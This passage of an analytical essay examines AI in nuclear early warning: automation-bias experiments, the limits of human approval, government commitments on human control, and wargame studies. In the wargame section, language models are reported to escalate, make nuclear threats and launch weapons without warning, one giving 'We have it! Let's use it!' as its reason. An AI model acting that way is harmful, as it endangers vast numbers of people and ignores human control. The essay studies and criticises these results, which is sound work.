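A filter that removes nearly all the harmless alarms would also remove the experience that taught NORAD's officers to expect an innocent explanation. An officer who sees one alarm in three years, from a system that is almost never wrong, may be right to trust it more than his predecessors would have, but he has no experience of dismissing a false alarm.

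### What June 1980 suggests about human approval

Podvig has used the alarms of June 1980 to argue that the usual safeguard, keeping a human in the loop to approve what a machine advises, guarantees little. SAC's officers gave a lot of weight to a display of random numbers even though their direct sensor displays were empty. They were following a checklist that had no entry for an officer who did not trust the display and could not explain what it was doing.

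Podvig then imagines an AI-generated assessment in place of those numbers. The officers at SAC could telephone NORAD, as they did in 1980, but the call might not settle anything if NORAD also didn't know how the assessment was produced. He thinks the choice of technology matters less than the design of the network and the assumptions behind its procedures. Officers whose procedures assume that an attack could come at any minute will tend to act on what the screen shows, whether it came from a chip or a neural network.

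He is persuasive about SAC's engine starts, where the person in the loop added very little. His argument is weaker as an account of the whole episode, because people ended both alarms and nothing irreversible happened. He may also understate how much the technology matters, because officers could contradict the display only by using sensor data they understood. If designers replaced the direct sensor displays with one fused picture, officers would still have the authority to reject a warning but much less basis for doing so.

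People also overrule machines that are right. In 1988 the crew of the USS Vincennes, an American warship, shot down an Iranian airliner. According to Kahn and colleagues, the ship's combat system had correctly identified the aircraft as civilian, but the crew, under extreme stress, rejected that identification. A procedure that simply encouraged officers to distrust the computer would not have helped.

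### Nine thousand people and an unfamiliar aircraft

Psychologists can measure how often people abandon their own answer for a machine's. *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (Horowitz and Kahn, 2023) reports the largest such experiment on a military task, with 9,000 adults in nine countries, including the United States, China and Russia. Each person had to decide whether an aircraft belonged to their own country's military or an enemy's, using features such as the shape of its tail. They did five practice rounds with feedback, then ten real ones in which they had 10 or 7 seconds and could see only part of the aircraft.

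Participants gave an answer, then usually received a recommendation from either an AI algorithm or a human analyst and could change their answer. The researchers described the adviser either as having had "extensive testing and training" or as still being tested. They also randomly varied whether the advice was right.

People switched in 23 percent of the rounds where they had the chance. For advice from an AI, the rate depended on how much they knew about the technology:

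| Background in AI | Estimated chance of switching after AI advice |
|---|---|
| Lowest | 20% |
| Middling, at the peak | 25% |
| Highest | 16% |

Horowitz and Kahn interpret this to mean that people who know a little about AI are overconfident and trust it too much, while those who know more can see its limits. That is plausible, but the table counts all switches, including sensible ones to a correct answer. There are also few participants at the top of the scale, since only 25 answered both of the survey's knowledge questions correctly.

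Kahn and colleagues repeated the experiment in May 2025 with 236 cadets from the US Military Academy at West Point and compared them with 702 civilians from the original sample who had also been to university and were 25 or younger. In the easier rounds, where a careful person could verify the answer by eye, the cadets switched to a wrong AI answer 3.9 percent of the time and the civilians 9.0 percent, counting rounds in which the AI was right. When the advice was wrong, the estimated rates were about 8 percent for cadets and 18 percent for civilians, after adjusting for differences such as age, sex and practice scores.

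This is encouraging, and it is the most direct evidence so far about people in military training, but the comparison with civilians has problems. The civilians took the survey in 2022, before chatbots became widespread. They got 52 percent of the practice rounds right, barely better than chance, against 77 percent for the cadets, and people who are guessing have good reason to take advice. The gap remained after a statistical adjustment for practice scores, but that may not remove the whole difference in skill. Horowitz himself told Defense One (2026) that the cadets' training was "probably not representative of the average military right now".

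Cadets were nearly twice as likely to switch their answers when the adviser was described as extensively tested (8.5 percent of rounds, compared with 4.6 percent when it was not). Kahn and colleagues treat this as good calibration, because a well-tested system normally deserves more trust. In the experiment, though, the description had nothing to do with whether the advice was right. A warning officer would see similar labels, such as NORAD's "high confidence" or the "high reliability" on the Soviet screen in 1983.

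Kahn and colleagues also report that both groups rejected correct AI advice in about 45 percent of rounds, which they call algorithm aversion. That figure probably exaggerates people's distrust. The 236 cadets each had five easy rounds, and four of the nine experimental conditions included AI advice, so about 524 easy rounds should have had it. The paper reports 516, so its count seems to include rounds in which a cadet was already right and the AI agreed, leaving no reason to switch. If so, the experiment provides much more evidence about accepting bad advice than about refusing good advice.

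The results may not apply to a warning centre. Half the advice in these experiments was wrong, whereas a military would adopt only a system that was nearly always right. A review by Lyell and Coiera, which Kahn and colleagues cite, found that people make more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate machines than with ones whose accuracy varies. The experiment also could not measure whether people miss a real threat when the machine gives no warning.

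In a fact-checking experiment, Agarwal, Moehring and Wolitzky (2026) found that people made less effort when they saw a confident AI prediction, but still gave the prediction too little weight, mainly because they were overconfident in their own judgement. The best policy in that setting was to automate the cases where the AI was confident and give people the uncertain ones. That policy would be dangerous for nuclear launches, where a confident error is the main thing to fear. The finding about effort is still relevant, because an officer's approval adds little protection if he doesn't examine the evidence when the AI is confident.

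Training may help with some of this. But *AI Safety and Automation Bias* (Kahn, Probasco and Kinoshita, 2024), a study of accidents in air defence, aviation and driving, found that even knowledgeable users can make obvious errors, and it recommends changing designs and procedures as well. An undergraduate thesis summarised in *AI-nuclear integration* put participants in a crisis like Petrov's, with an AI system advising them, and also reports evidence of automation bias. There has not yet been a comparable public test with serving warning officers.

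### Language models at war

Other studies test how AI systems, mostly the large language models behind chatbots, behave when they make the decisions themselves. In an early test, five models tended to escalate, and some used nuclear weapons without warning, according to Asia Financial's *US Asks China to Declare AI Will Never Control Its Nuclear Arms*. One model gave "We have it! Let's use it!" as its reason for launching. It was GPT-4-Base, a version of OpenAI's GPT-4 without the later training on human feedback.

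Later studies used more capable models. The subtitle of *AI Arms and Influence* (2026) attributes "sophisticated reasoning" to them in simulated nuclear crises, but that does not mean they showed restraint. According to Pravda.Ru, King's College London found that advanced models resorted to nuclear blackmail or escalation in 95 percent of simulated crises. The figure is second-hand and combines threats with other forms of escalation, so it is not the share of games in which a model fired a nuclear weapon. *The Nuclear Decision-Making Benchmark* (2026) extends this kind of testing to the spread of nuclear weapons and arms control.

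These games are weak evidence about any system that a military might deploy. Language models are trained on many thrillers and strategy books in which crises escalate, so a prompt that announces a nuclear crisis may lead a model to escalate too. The designer of the game also chooses which moves are available and how to score them. Human players take risks in games that they would avoid in life, so researchers need to compare a model with people playing under the same rules before they can call it unusually aggressive. Results from a 2023 model are also little guide to how a 2026 model would behave.

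The larger problem is that the games mostly test the wrong task. No nuclear power has announced plans to let a chatbot choose between war and peace. It is easier to imagine a staff officer asking one to summarise a warning or list the president's options. A bias towards escalation would matter there because the list could leave out the option of waiting. A more useful test would give a model the conflicting displays of 3 June 1980, without indicating which was faulty, and check whether its summary mentioned that the satellites and radars had detected nothing.

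### Human control of what?

Governments have made several promises about AI and nuclear weapons, and the differences in wording matter for warning systems. The most prominent came on 16 November 2024, when Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed the need "to maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons". Congress similarly made it US policy, in the defence authorisation act for fiscal year 2025, that AI should not compromise nuclear safeguards, including the principle that people must act to carry out a president's decision.

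*Possible risks of the integration of artificial intelligence* (2025), a UN General Assembly resolution, is the broadest text and quotes a joint French and British policy.

| Commitment | What people are to control | Does it cover AI in warning? |
|---|---|---|
| Biden and Xi, 2024 | The decision to use nuclear weapons | No |
| US defence act, fiscal year 2025 | Carrying out the president's decision | Not directly |
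| France and Britain | "All actions critical to informing and executing" decisions | Probably, if a warning counts as critical |
| UN General Assembly, 2025 | Command, control and communications systems | Probably, although the text does not mention warning sensors |

Under the first two, an AI system could detect the launch, combine the data, rate the attack as 99 percent certain and draft the options without breaking the commitment, as long as the president made the choice. The president would control the decision, but almost all the information behind it would come from the AI system.

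The UN General Assembly adopted its resolution on 1 December 2025 by 118 votes to 9, with 44 abstentions. It demanded human control and oversight of these systems and urged nuclear-armed states to publish policies ruling out AI that starts nuclear decisions by itself. Such resolutions do not bind governments. RSIS's *Global Governance of the AI-Nuclear Nexus* (2026) reports that all the nuclear-armed states abstained or voted against it. France was among the eight opponents at the committee stage, according to Reaching Critical Will's *First Committee Monitor, Vol. 23, No. 6*, although France's stated policy overlaps with much of the resolution.

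The United States also voted no. It had objected to a companion resolution on military AI on the grounds that it might lead to "a global governance regime" with central control over the technology, and Arms Control Association's *U.S., Russia Oppose UN Resolutions on Military Use of AI* attributes both votes to the same outlook. The companion resolution, which mainly set up informal talks in Geneva, passed 167 to 5. Most governments are evidently willing to discuss military AI, but those with nuclear weapons don't want the Assembly to define human control for them.

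Washington and Beijing have since made more progress, agreeing in September 2026 to hold regular talks on AI and to set up a channel for reporting AI incidents. ChinaTechNews' *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both announcements, which match closely except that the White House wrote "super intelligence" where China wrote "AI". Neither announcement defines an incident. War on the Rocks' *Can Washington and China Build Confidence Around AI and Stability?* (2026) points out that the arrangement has no means of enforcement or verification and is better understood as a way to reduce misunderstandings.

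If an AI system caused a false alert and one country sent up its bombers in response, a quick message might stop the other country from reacting to them. The message would have to reach the people watching the radar screens. In 1995, Norway notified Russia before launching a research rocket, but the notice didn't reach the Russian radar operators.

The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said in November that the two governments also expected to share methods for testing advanced models and for keeping "human judgment firmly in command", according to Sputnik's *US, China Launch New AI Dialogue* (2026). Later that month he said President Trump and Xi had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made using AI. Such an agreement would go well beyond the 2024 statement and might cover warning systems, but VOA's *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*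 notes that no written statement from the talks mentioned it.

Russia has been harder to bring into an agreement on human control over nuclear use. Before the Shenzhen summit of 19 November 2026, Pravda.Ru relayed a newspaper report that Russia, China and the United States were seeking one. In the *China-Russia-U.S. Heads of State Declaration toward Peace* (2026), published by Xinhua, the three leaders promised a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks but did not mention AI.

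Some researchers want more precise commitments. Tianjiao Jiang, of Fudan University in Shanghai, told the US and Chinese governments that they need a shared definition of "meaningful human control", since each could otherwise use the phrase for a different degree of automation. According to The Straits Times, Melanie Sisson, of the Brookings Institution, argued that only people should be able to start an AI-enabled cyberattack on the other side's nuclear command systems. Her proposal would also help with warning, because a cyberattack that cuts communications can look like the start of a war, as the dead telephone lines did in 1961.

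The 2024 article in War on the Rocks proposes a maximum acceptable probability of accidental launch that no combination of AI and older equipment could exceed. Nuclear power regulators take a similar approach. But published estimates for nuclear war are so uncertain that a government could probably find a calculation to satisfy almost any limit. The method would be more useful for comparing two designs, such as the same classifier with and without a direct sensor display beside it.
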